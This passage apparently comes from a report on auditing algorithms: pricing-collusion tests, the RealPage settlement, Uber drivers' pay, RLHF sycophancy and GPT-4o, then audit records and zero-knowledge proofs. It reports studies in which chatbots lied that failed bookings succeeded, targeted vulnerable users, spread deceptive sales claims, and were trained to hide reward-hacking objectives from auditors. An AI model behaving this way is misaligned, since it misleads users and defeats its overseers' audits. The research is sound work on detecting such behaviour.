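where *k* is the number of possible prices, *p*_max the highest price, *r* the permitted regret and π_min the lowest probability of charging any price. Here α is the accepted chance of error. With two prices, a permitted regret of 5% of the highest price and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 2 million rounds if each price has at least a 10% chance. If the lowest probability is 1%, it gives about 166 million. Fewer rounds might be enough in practice, but the researchers themselves say that the method best suits online markets with very frequent sales. More random pricing would reduce the number of rounds, at the cost of making the seller charge bad prices more often.

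The original test could not pass a seller that never tried some of its possible prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) removed this restriction in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. Since sales shouldn't rise when the price does, their test assumes the worst case for the seller, which is that an untried price would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller did try. For a shop that charges £2.99 and never £3.00, this adds at most a penny of regret per sale, so the shop can still pass.

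### When the test gives the wrong answer

The same assumption can make an honest seller fail the test. Suppose the seller in the worked example could also have charged £9 but never did. Under the assumption, in the rounds when it sold 20 units at £8, it could have sold 20 at £9, for a profit of £100 instead of £80. If it would really have sold only 15, its profit would have been £75, so £8 was the better price. Hartline and colleagues accept such errors because they think the seller should have to provide the evidence that it is competing.

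A seller can also fail the test through incompetence, because an algorithm that prices badly will have high regret even if its prices are too low and no competitor is involved. The researchers think a company seeking profit has little reason to use such an algorithm. That is a fair reason to require companies to use better software, but a failed test would be weak evidence that a particular company colluded.

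The error in the other direction comes from not knowing the seller's costs. A price of £10 may be too high for a seller with costs of £4 but sensible for one with costs of £7. The test resolves this uncertainty in the seller's favour by using whichever plausible cost produces the lowest regret.

To see how much this matters, the researchers simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20. In most of 100 runs, each a million rounds long, the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret at its true cost was about 0.012, so it would fail a test with a threshold of 0.006. If the auditor had to allow for costs as high as 0.30, the estimate fell to about 0.003 and the seller passed. Auditors can remedy this by investigating the seller's actual costs, and companies that supply pricing software could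 be required to log the cost figure each customer enters.

The result also applies only to the run that the auditor examined. A seller who flipped a coin to choose between a colluding algorithm and a competitive one would pass the audit if the competitive one was chosen. Hartline and colleagues argue that no test based only on observed prices and sales could avoid this limitation.

### RealPage and the data that landlords shared

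RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords of apartment buildings. The US government sued it in 2024. According to a passage from the government's allegations quoted by Common Dreams, competing landlords agreed to share nonpublic information about their rents and lease terms, and RealPage used that information to train and run the software. Prosecutors could therefore point to communication between competitors, which the simulated sellers never had, and didn't need to show that algorithms had learned to collude by themselves. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) summarise the complaint as alleging that RealPage acted as "an algorithmic cartel manager".

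The Justice Department and RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025, according to the law firm Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*. The table gives the main terms, as listed in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* and Rental Housing Journal's *RealPage Agrees to Proposed Justice Department Settlement Over Rent Price-Fixing*.

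| Activity | What the settlement would require |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Stop using competitors' nonpublic, competitively sensitive data |
| Training the models | Use nonpublic data only if it is at least 12 months old, and no data from active leases |
| Modelling local differences | Estimate no geographic effect for an area smaller than a state |
| Designing features | Remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices |
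| Gathering information | Stop surveying the market for competitively sensitive data |

RealPage would also have to accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the government's case against property managers that used the software. The terms would last seven years but could end after four, according to Mondaq. The settlement includes no financial penalty or admission of wrongdoing (LegalTech Monitor, 2025), and it needed a federal court's approval. Three large rental companies that used RealPage's products also settled (Weld, *RealPage, Greystar, Other Landlords Agree to Settlement in DOJ Antitrust Lawsuit*).

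Most of these terms concern the software's inputs and features, so a monitor can check compliance from data files and model versions without estimating what rents would otherwise have been. But RealPage could comply fully while rents stayed high. The American Antitrust Institute questioned whether the settlement terms would achieve their aims and urged the Justice Department to monitor whether they do.

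A critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. Simulations by Calvano and colleagues give this objection some support, because their algorithms colluded using only each other's past prices. To find out whether the settlement worked, an auditor would need to study rents as well as data files, for example by comparing rents in buildings that use the software with rents in similar buildings that don't.

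### What Uber drivers' own records showed

In the UK, researchers examined Uber drivers' pay without the company's cooperation or a court case. Until 2023, Uber took a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. Then it introduced "dynamic pricing", which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber stopped showing drivers what passengers paid and barred them from asking.

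UK data protection law lets people request the data a company holds about them. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes such requests for drivers. They combined Uber's own records on 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The records included passengers' fares, which the researchers matched to drivers' payments by time because the data had no trip numbers.

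After the change, Uber's median share of a fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half. An Uber spokesman had responded to earlier press reports of high shares by saying that they were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the company's share had been stable for years. Uber's mean share was still 25%, which partly supports his claim.

Uber can keep more money without raising its average percentage per trip if it takes a larger share of more expensive trips. For example, if it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £13 of the £40. A flat 25% would give it £10. Binns and colleagues found this pattern in Uber's fares. The revenue Uber kept for each hour that drivers spent on trips, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which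 includes the pandemic, because the fare data for the following year were unusable.

Drivers' average inflation-adjusted hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for jobs, fell from £22.20 to £19.06 in the year after the change. Without waiting time, it fell only from £37.01 to £35.91, so longer waits probably explain most of the drop. Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

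Pay also stopped following its old pattern. A model trained on 2022 trips was useless for predicting pay in 2023, but one trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well. Drivers' experience became much less useful for a time, although someone with enough new data could have learned the new pattern.

Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting times, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed. Drivers at a workshop blamed longer waits partly on a recruitment drive. The volunteers may also have had more problems with Uber than other drivers, and they were a tiny fraction of its roughly 100,000 UK drivers. The evidence that Uber's share began to vary from trip to trip is much stronger, because the variation is directly visible in the records and the old formula didn't allow it.

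An auditor can't tell from the records what Uber's algorithm is designed to maximise. Taking more from expensive trips could be meant to increase profit per trip, or to increase the number of completed trips by subsidising cheap ones. The data include trips on which Uber paid the driver more than the passenger paid, which is consistent with the second explanation. To choose between these explanations, an auditor would need the objective function or design documents.

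Uber's rollout dates could be enough to measure how dynamic pricing changed drivers' pay. It started in London in February 2023 and reached the rest of the UK by that summer, but Uber hasn't published the date for each region. With those dates, researchers could compare drivers' pay during the same weeks in regions that had switched and regions that hadn't yet.

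## Tracing a chatbot's behaviour to the feedback it was trained on

A company can also produce flattery by optimising a number, though flattery is harder to measure than a driver's pay. Chatbot companies train their models partly on people's approval of answers. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, the chatbot can learn to agree without anyone at the company asking for that.

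Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as a tendency to affirm what a user states or implies even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgment. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the word more broadly, for a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, which includes plain flattery.

### From a rater's choice to a chatbot's answer

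In the usual method, a model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. The company collects many such choices and uses them to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score, *r*. The most common version assumes that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

If raters choose A 60% of the time, the scores that fit best differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

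The company then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores, while limiting how far it moves from the original model. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(β*r*),

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

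Suppose a user says something false. The original model agrees in 20% of its answers, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 60% of the time. (The figures are invented.)

| Training pressure (β) | Share of answers that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

The raters had only a mild preference, but strong training turns it into near-constant agreement.

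An auditor can't predict how training will change the rate of agreement only by counting how often agreement wins. Suppose raters prefer agreement to a correction 60% of the time, except for one agreeing answer in ten that is so fawning they prefer it only 2% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average score is slightly lower than a correction's. Training with a β of 5 would still raise agreement from 20% to 63%, because the chatbot would drop the fawning answers and keep the subtler ones. The auditor therefore needs to examine the highest-scoring answers as well as the averages.

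Shapira and colleagues checked how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer, then scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They also had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. This is good evidence that the reward model's preference determines whether sycophancy rises or falls, although the theory assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation.

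They also derived a remedy that subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the first example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 20%. To apply it, the company would need software that reliably detects agreement, and a chatbot trained against that software might learn to exploit its mistakes.

Commercial aims can influence training through a company's choice of whose ratings to use. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain why companies might prefer users' ratings to those of paid raters. Users provide them free, the ratings can help a company personalise answers, and satisfied users may spend more time on the product. However, Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that people who rate answers to their own questions will reward agreement more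 than independent raters do, because they share the misconceptions in those questions.

A commercial aim can also affect a chatbot's behaviour through the weight a company gives to users' approval, or the test a new version must pass before launch. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 involved both.

### What happened to GPT-4o

OpenAI released the update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

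OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software blogger, called the first "relatively thin" and welcomed the second as much more thorough.

In the second account, OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the model's memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

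Some invented scores show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals based on approval score the frank answer 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9. The frank answer has the higher total as long as approval makes up less than 40% of the weight. If two separate changes each move 25% of the weight to approval, the frank answer still scores higher when either change is tested alone. Together they move 50%, and the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65.

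OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

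The launch test had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers, and how much they use the product. If a model has learned to earn approval by flattering people, a test that measures approval will probably make it look better.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour or personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, try some versions with volunteers first, and announce even small updates. In its first account, it had promised to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight in training.

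### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

OpenAI knew some of these things directly and inferred others.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | OpenAI's knowledge of its own training |
| No launch test tracked sycophancy | OpenAI's knowledge of its own tests |
| Managers launched because users responded well | OpenAI's knowledge of its own decision |
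| The combined changes weakened the main reward signal | Inference ("we believe") |
| User feedback amplified the shift | Inference ("likely") |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

The return to the earlier version is evidence that the update as a whole caused the problem. To find out which part did, OpenAI could have run an ablation, retraining the model with every change except the thumbs signal and measuring sycophancy again. It reported no such result in either account, nor any weights or test scores. The second account appeared only a week after the release, and OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment".

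Outsiders could confirm that the chatbot flattered people, but they had to rely on OpenAI's word for the cause. To repeat the company's analysis, they would have needed the users' ratings, the reward models, the training code and the weights on each signal, and OpenAI released none of these with its accounts. Its explanation is plausible, because the company was admitting a mistake and the mechanism it described fits the later theory, but the evidence it published does not establish that the thumbs signal was the main cause.

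### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Researchers can run the missing kind of experiment on smaller models. Williams and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe, and trained it further to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected new conversations and updated the chatbot on those with especially good or bad ratings.

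The researchers built four kinds of conversation, in which users asked for support with a personal problem, help with a booking, advice about trying something harmful, or views on politics. In the booking conversations, the tool always failed, but users couldn't see this.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreed with extreme political opinions. In the booking conversations it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. Nobody had told it to lie, but users tended to give bad ratings when it admitted an error.

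The researchers then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from details of their background and behaved properly with almost everyone else. The same trained model treated each group according to what that group had rewarded, which makes the feedback a convincing cause of its behaviour.

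An average over all users would hide this harm, as it can with YouTube's violative view rate. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2% of users. The 2% was a setting in the experiment, not an estimate of how many real people are vulnerable. But OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o episode, and 2% of that would be 10 million people.

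Two safeguards worked less well than the researchers expected. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. The other safeguard used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking conversations, this stopped the chatbot from lying about whether a booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead.

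Having the chatbot write out its reasoning before answering was little help, because it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The study used only simulated users, and the researchers chose what those users would reward. They acknowledge that the conversations about trying something harmful were unrealistic, because a simulated user who took the bad advice then had a good experience. The study shows what a chatbot can learn from exploitable feedback, but not how much of the feedback companies collect is exploitable.

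### Training models to win sales, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models on goals closer to a company's own. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the version most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave for their choices.

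El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items for each task and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false claims and other harms. The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 means the audience preferred the trained model 55% of the time.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
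| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misleading content became more common in five of the six rows, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Llama's social media posts were the exception, gaining attention while becoming more accurate.

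The effect is easy to overstate. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods. The 14% rise, for Llama trained with text feedback, amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. The effect on Qwen's social media posts was much larger, with about 32 more posts in 1,024 containing disinformation.

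The harms also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people with age, income and similar details instead of short biographies, misrepresentation and populist language still increased on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

In one check, real people chose between pitches from the original Llama and the trained one, and preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. That is close to the simulated result and suggests the gain in persuasion was real. It doesn't show that false claims caused the gain, since the trained pitches may also have been better written. El and Zou also didn't train comparison models in the same way on randomly chosen messages, so some of the increase in false claims could come from the extra training itself rather than the goal of winning.

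A seller could try something similar today with few obstacles. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's public service, OpenAI rejected the job because of its election content. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Working backwards from the feedback

In these experiments, researchers change the goal and observe the result. An auditor who starts with a flattering chatbot has to work back from the behaviour to the goal, and can begin by finding out what the raters rewarded.

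Movva, Milli and colleagues analyse feedback data without deciding beforehand what to look for in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026). They use a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks down a model's internal numbers into features that people can often interpret, such as informality or the refusal of a request. They then check which features predict the raters' choices. Across seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of what an opaque model could predict about those choices.

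Preferences differed between the datasets. Reddit users preferred jokes and an informal style, while the raters in two other datasets disliked them. Users of LMArena, a site where people vote on anonymous chatbots' answers, tended to vote against refusals, so training on their votes could teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. A company that added these votes to its training data for commercial reasons might therefore weaken its safety training unintentionally.

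Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences raters expressed from those a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair flatter the user equally, the raters' choices can't show whether they like flattery. Other influences on their choices may not appear in the answers at all. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit for bias that depends on the rater's state instead of on whether an answer agrees with the user.

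*Training-data attribution* is more specific, because it tries to identify which examples shaped a particular answer. The ideal measure of an example's influence is

ln P(answer | trained with the example) − ln P(answer | trained without it).

Computing each training example's exact effect on an answer would mean retraining the model once per example, so practical methods estimate it. One approach is to estimate how much a small training step on an example would change the probability of the answer.

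To trace the behaviour of a chatbot trained on approval, an auditor usually has to estimate the effect of removing a whole group of ratings rather than a single one. If 100,000 users gave a thumbs-up to flattery, removing any one of those ratings would change almost nothing. The auditor also has to trace two stages of training, because the ratings affect the chatbot only through the reward model, and errors can enter at both stages.

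### Blind audits of a planted objective

In a *blind audit*, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective, then ask auditors who don't know the objective to find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can measure how well the auditors' methods work.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high reward by exploiting flaws in how it was scored, and not to admit this. Four teams with different access investigated the model, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. In another exercise, questioning the models was not enough to identify those deliberately underperforming. The four teams in the first exercise were too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill, and a team can't repeat an exercise once it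 knows the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues got round this by using an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, deference to users who are wrong, and attempts to make users emotionally attached. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit to it, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

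| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus supplying the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus altering the model's interior to make it more honest | 22.3% |

For the techniques in the second, third and fourth rows, another AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

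Tools that used access to the model's interior raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on those trained most effectively not to confess. Altering the model to make it more honest made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The best techniques still require more than a customer's chat window, so a company would have to give outside auditors additional ways to query the model.

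The agent reliably found constant flattery through ordinary chat, but it rarely detected when a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent could make that model write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed up on these claims and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. An auditor could try the same technique on a chatbot suspected of treating vulnerable users differently, as the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment did.

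Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across the tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that all of these models may be easier to audit than a commercial one, because the researchers planted each behaviour with narrow, explicit training. The agent also had to name only the behaviour, not the data or reward signal that produced it. In an audit of a commercial chatbot, there would be no known answer to check the agent's guesses against.

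## Keeping records that make later reconstruction possible

If a company recorded what it changed in a system, and why, at the time of each change, later auditors could check their guesses against those records. Several proposals specify what the company should record. They don't depend on anyone predicting the harm correctly, because their aim is to preserve the evidence an investigator would need if something went wrong.

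### What to write down

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, describe an audit that a company's own staff carry out before launching a product. The auditors first establish what the product is for and whom it might harm. They find out who built each part, interview those people and collect the documents the team should have produced, such as descriptions of the training data. They then test for the failures they anticipated and agree with the engineers on what to fix.

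These records go into a *design history file*, modelled on the documentation of each design stage that US law requires from makers of medical devices. The file should let someone reconstruct the key decisions behind an algorithm. The interviews are important because auditors ask about the values behind each metric, such as why a team might accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases, and those reasons wouldn't appear in the finished model.

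A feed keeps changing after launch. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that a company updates whenever it changes what a system optimises. An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presents it as a complement to existing documentation for datasets and models.

A Reward Report lists the metrics in the objective function and any others that designers use to tune the system. The second group includes metrics used in launch rules, so an accurate report would reveal a viewing-time goal that someone checking only the training code would miss. The report also explains how the designers combined several terms into one score, which harms they monitor but do not optimise against, and what would trigger a review. A changelog records each update and the reason for it.

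Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, to write one of these reports. Their questions included how often Meta would retrain the model, what outputs would make it take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its operation. The example shows that a company can use the format for a real product, but not whether an investigator could use the report to explain a harm.

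*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from English administrative law. Judges reviewing a public body's decision generally ask whether the body followed a proper process, not whether they would have decided differently. A reviewer could likewise examine much of an automated system without understanding how the model works internally. The records would range from minutes of the board meeting that approved the system to the outputs it produced. They should include the options people dismissed and, because daily practice often differs from written procedure, what staff actually did.

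*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) focuses on data that passes between systems and companies. Suppose a video app buys content labels from a supplier whose software labels a self-harm video as music. The app's filter lets the video through, and an engineer who examined only the filter would find it working correctly. A record of where each piece of data came from would let the engineer trace the error to the supplier.

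| Proposal | What it records | Audit questions it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Expected harms, test results and who built each part | Which design choice caused the outcome, and who should answer for it |
| Reward Report | What the system optimises and how that changes | Which design choice caused the outcome |
| Reviewability | Decisions, dismissed options, inputs and outputs | What the system did, and who should answer for it |
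| Decision provenance | Where data came from and where it went | What the system did, which part failed, and who ran that part |

Proving that the algorithm caused an outcome still requires comparing the outcome with a baseline. The records can help by showing which alternatives the company considered and preserving the versions needed to test them.

### A record of one change

Suppose the video app raises the weight on a predicted reply from 3 to 10. The record below is invented and follows the general approach of a Reward Report.

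| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Change | Reply weight raised from 3 to 10 for all users on 12 January 2026; like weight stays at 1 |
| Reason | Conversations should bring more people back each week |
| Launch rule | Weekly return rate must rise; abuse reports must not rise by more than 2% |
| Test | Four weeks, with users assigned at random |
| Metrics that moved | Weekly return rate up 0.3%; replies up 11%; share of users glad they visited down 0.8 points |
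| Harms monitored | Hostile posts up from 4% to 6% of the feed; abuse reports up 1.5% |
| Alternatives rejected | Weight of 5: return rate up 0.1%, hostile posts at 4.5%. Weight of 10 only between friends: return rate up 0.2%, hostile posts at 4.1%. Both rejected for smaller gains |
| Owner | Head of feed ranking, who approved the launch after a safety analyst objected |
| Next review | 12 April, or sooner if hostile posts exceed 7% |
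| Versions | Ranking model 412, filter 38, training data up to 20 November 2025; copies of all three kept for two years |

An investigator who found this record a year later could answer some questions but not others.

| Later question | Can the record answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the change increase hostile posts? | Yes, by two percentage points on average during the test |
| Did anyone know before launch? | Yes, because the test result and the analyst's objection came first |
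| Did the company have a less harmful option? | Yes. The friends-only version kept two-thirds of the gain in the return rate with almost no increase in hostile posts |
| Did teenagers see more self-harm videos? | No, because nobody measured this |
| Why did one teenager get twelve distressing videos in a row? | Not by itself. It identifies the versions to replay, but the auditor also needs that teenager's history and the candidate videos |
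| Did creators start making angrier videos? | No, because the test was too short |
| Would ranking by survey answers have been better? | No, because the team didn't test it |
| Was the higher return rate worth the extra hostility? | No, because this is a value judgment |

The results for rejected alternatives may be the most useful entry in the record. Without them, the company could truthfully say that the new weight brought people back, and an auditor would need a new experiment to discover that a milder change did nearly as well. X's former head of product gave no such results when he described the changes to X's reply predictor.

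The stated reason is harder to trust, because a manager whose bonus depended on replies could write that the aim was to bring people back. An auditor could compare the stated reason with messages from the time and with the team's other decisions. If the team also launched changes that raised replies but lowered the return rate, it would be doubtful.

### Proving that nobody altered the record

A company facing a complaint has an incentive to improve its old records. It can show that it hasn't done so by using a *cryptographic commitment*, which fixes the contents of a file without revealing them:

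1. On launch day, the company adds a long random number to the record and runs the file through a *hash function*. This turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing a single digit in the file produces a different string.
2. The company publishes the string and keeps the file private.
3. When an auditor asks for the record, the company hands over the file, including the random number. The auditor runs it through the same function and checks that the strings match.

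If the file contained only the reply weight and no random number, an outsider could discover the weight by hashing every plausible value and seeing which result matched.

A match is strong evidence that the file hasn't changed since the company published the string, but the file could have been false from the start. The company could also commit to two records containing different reasons and later reveal the more flattering one. Numbering the commitments and requiring the company to open all of them would make this much harder.

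### Proving what a hidden model did

A company can apply the same method to a model's internal numbers, but an auditor who never sees the model needs more, such as a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a citizen who proves that their income is below the $30,000 limit for a benefit without revealing the income.

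The company first publishes a hash of the model's weights. It then runs the model on an input and releases the output with a proof that the model with that hash produced it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) uses this method to connect published test results to the model that customers later use. If the proof for the test results and the proof for a customer's output contain the same hash, the company hasn't swapped the tested model for another.

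Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, extend the method to training. The company commits to its training data, uses public random numbers to set the order in which the model sees the data, and proves that it carried out each training step correctly. It then commits to the finished model. An auditor can send the company a calculation to run on the hidden data and model, such as checking whether a recommender suppresses certain posts, and the company returns the answer with a proof. The cost was as low as $10 for a small recommender and $108 for an image classifier.

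Proving how a large model was trained is much harder. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, note that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model far smaller than today's language models. They therefore leave training out of the proof. The auditor chooses a measure, and the company commits to its finished language model. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that commitment, so the company can't adjust the model to suit them. The company then proves the model's score on those texts.

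Producing the proofs took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times come from benchmarks of the main operations and don't cover everything a complete proof would need. Proving even a single answer takes substantially more computation than generating it, according to *zkComposer* (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it looked at offered such proofs as a product, and judged the overhead too high for commercial use with the most advanced models.

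None of these proofs can show that the objective was reasonable. Even if the video app proved that it trained its model to maximise viewing time, on exactly the data it had committed to, and that this model chose the teenager's twelve videos, the feed could still be harmful. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't protect against someone manipulating the training data. The proofs don't cover the launch rule or the ranking weights unless the company includes them in the calculation, and no proof can establish why a manager approved them.

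### Recording what AI agents tell one another

Reconstruction becomes harder when several AI agents give one another instructions. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system for dividing responsibility among them. Each agent signs its messages and states in each one which earlier messages it is acting on and what effect it intends. The system seals the messages in batches and links each batch to the one before, so that later tampering is detectable.

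After a bad outcome, the software works backwards through the cited messages. It discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome and grades the rest using Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. It then reruns events without each supposed cause to check whether the outcome would still have happened. It also compares each agent's conduct with the duties the operator registered beforehand. Because the software assesses cause and fault separately, it can identify an agent as a cause without finding it at fault, or show that an agent broke a rule without affecting the outcome.

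In one test, three language models worked on each school mathematics problem, another combined their answers, and two more planned and checked the work. The researchers introduced faults and measured how far each method's assignment of responsibility was from the correct one, with zero meaning no error. Audita's error was 0.159, compared with 0.223 for a method based on Shapley values and 0.589 for a language model asked to identify the model at fault. In 138 of 145 failures, the model that combined the answers shared responsibility with one that had solved the problem wrongly, so blaming a single model would have been incomplete.

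In simulated accidents based on public records of robot injuries, Audita assigned responsibility correctly every time. It also held nobody responsible in 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, whereas the language models always named someone.

These comparisons favour Audita because the correct answers use the same duty-based idea of responsibility that it was built to calculate. Without the duties, its error on the mathematics problems rose to 0.408. Changing the duties while keeping the causal facts the same changed who was found culpable in 69.8% of cases. An operator that writes lenient duties for its own agents could therefore get a lenient verdict even from an accurate log.

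There is more convincing evidence that signing and sealing the messages helps. Forged messages didn't change the verdict when the log was signed, but with an unsigned copy of the log, they caused an innocent agent to be blamed in all 450 attempts.

Audita assumes that investigators can rerun the agents exactly, that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination outside that channel, Audita missed some of the responsibility, although it didn't assign any agent too much. On 184 ordinary logs from runs that nobody could repeat, a reduced version identified the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, slightly less often than the language models did. Computing time doubles with each additional possible cause.

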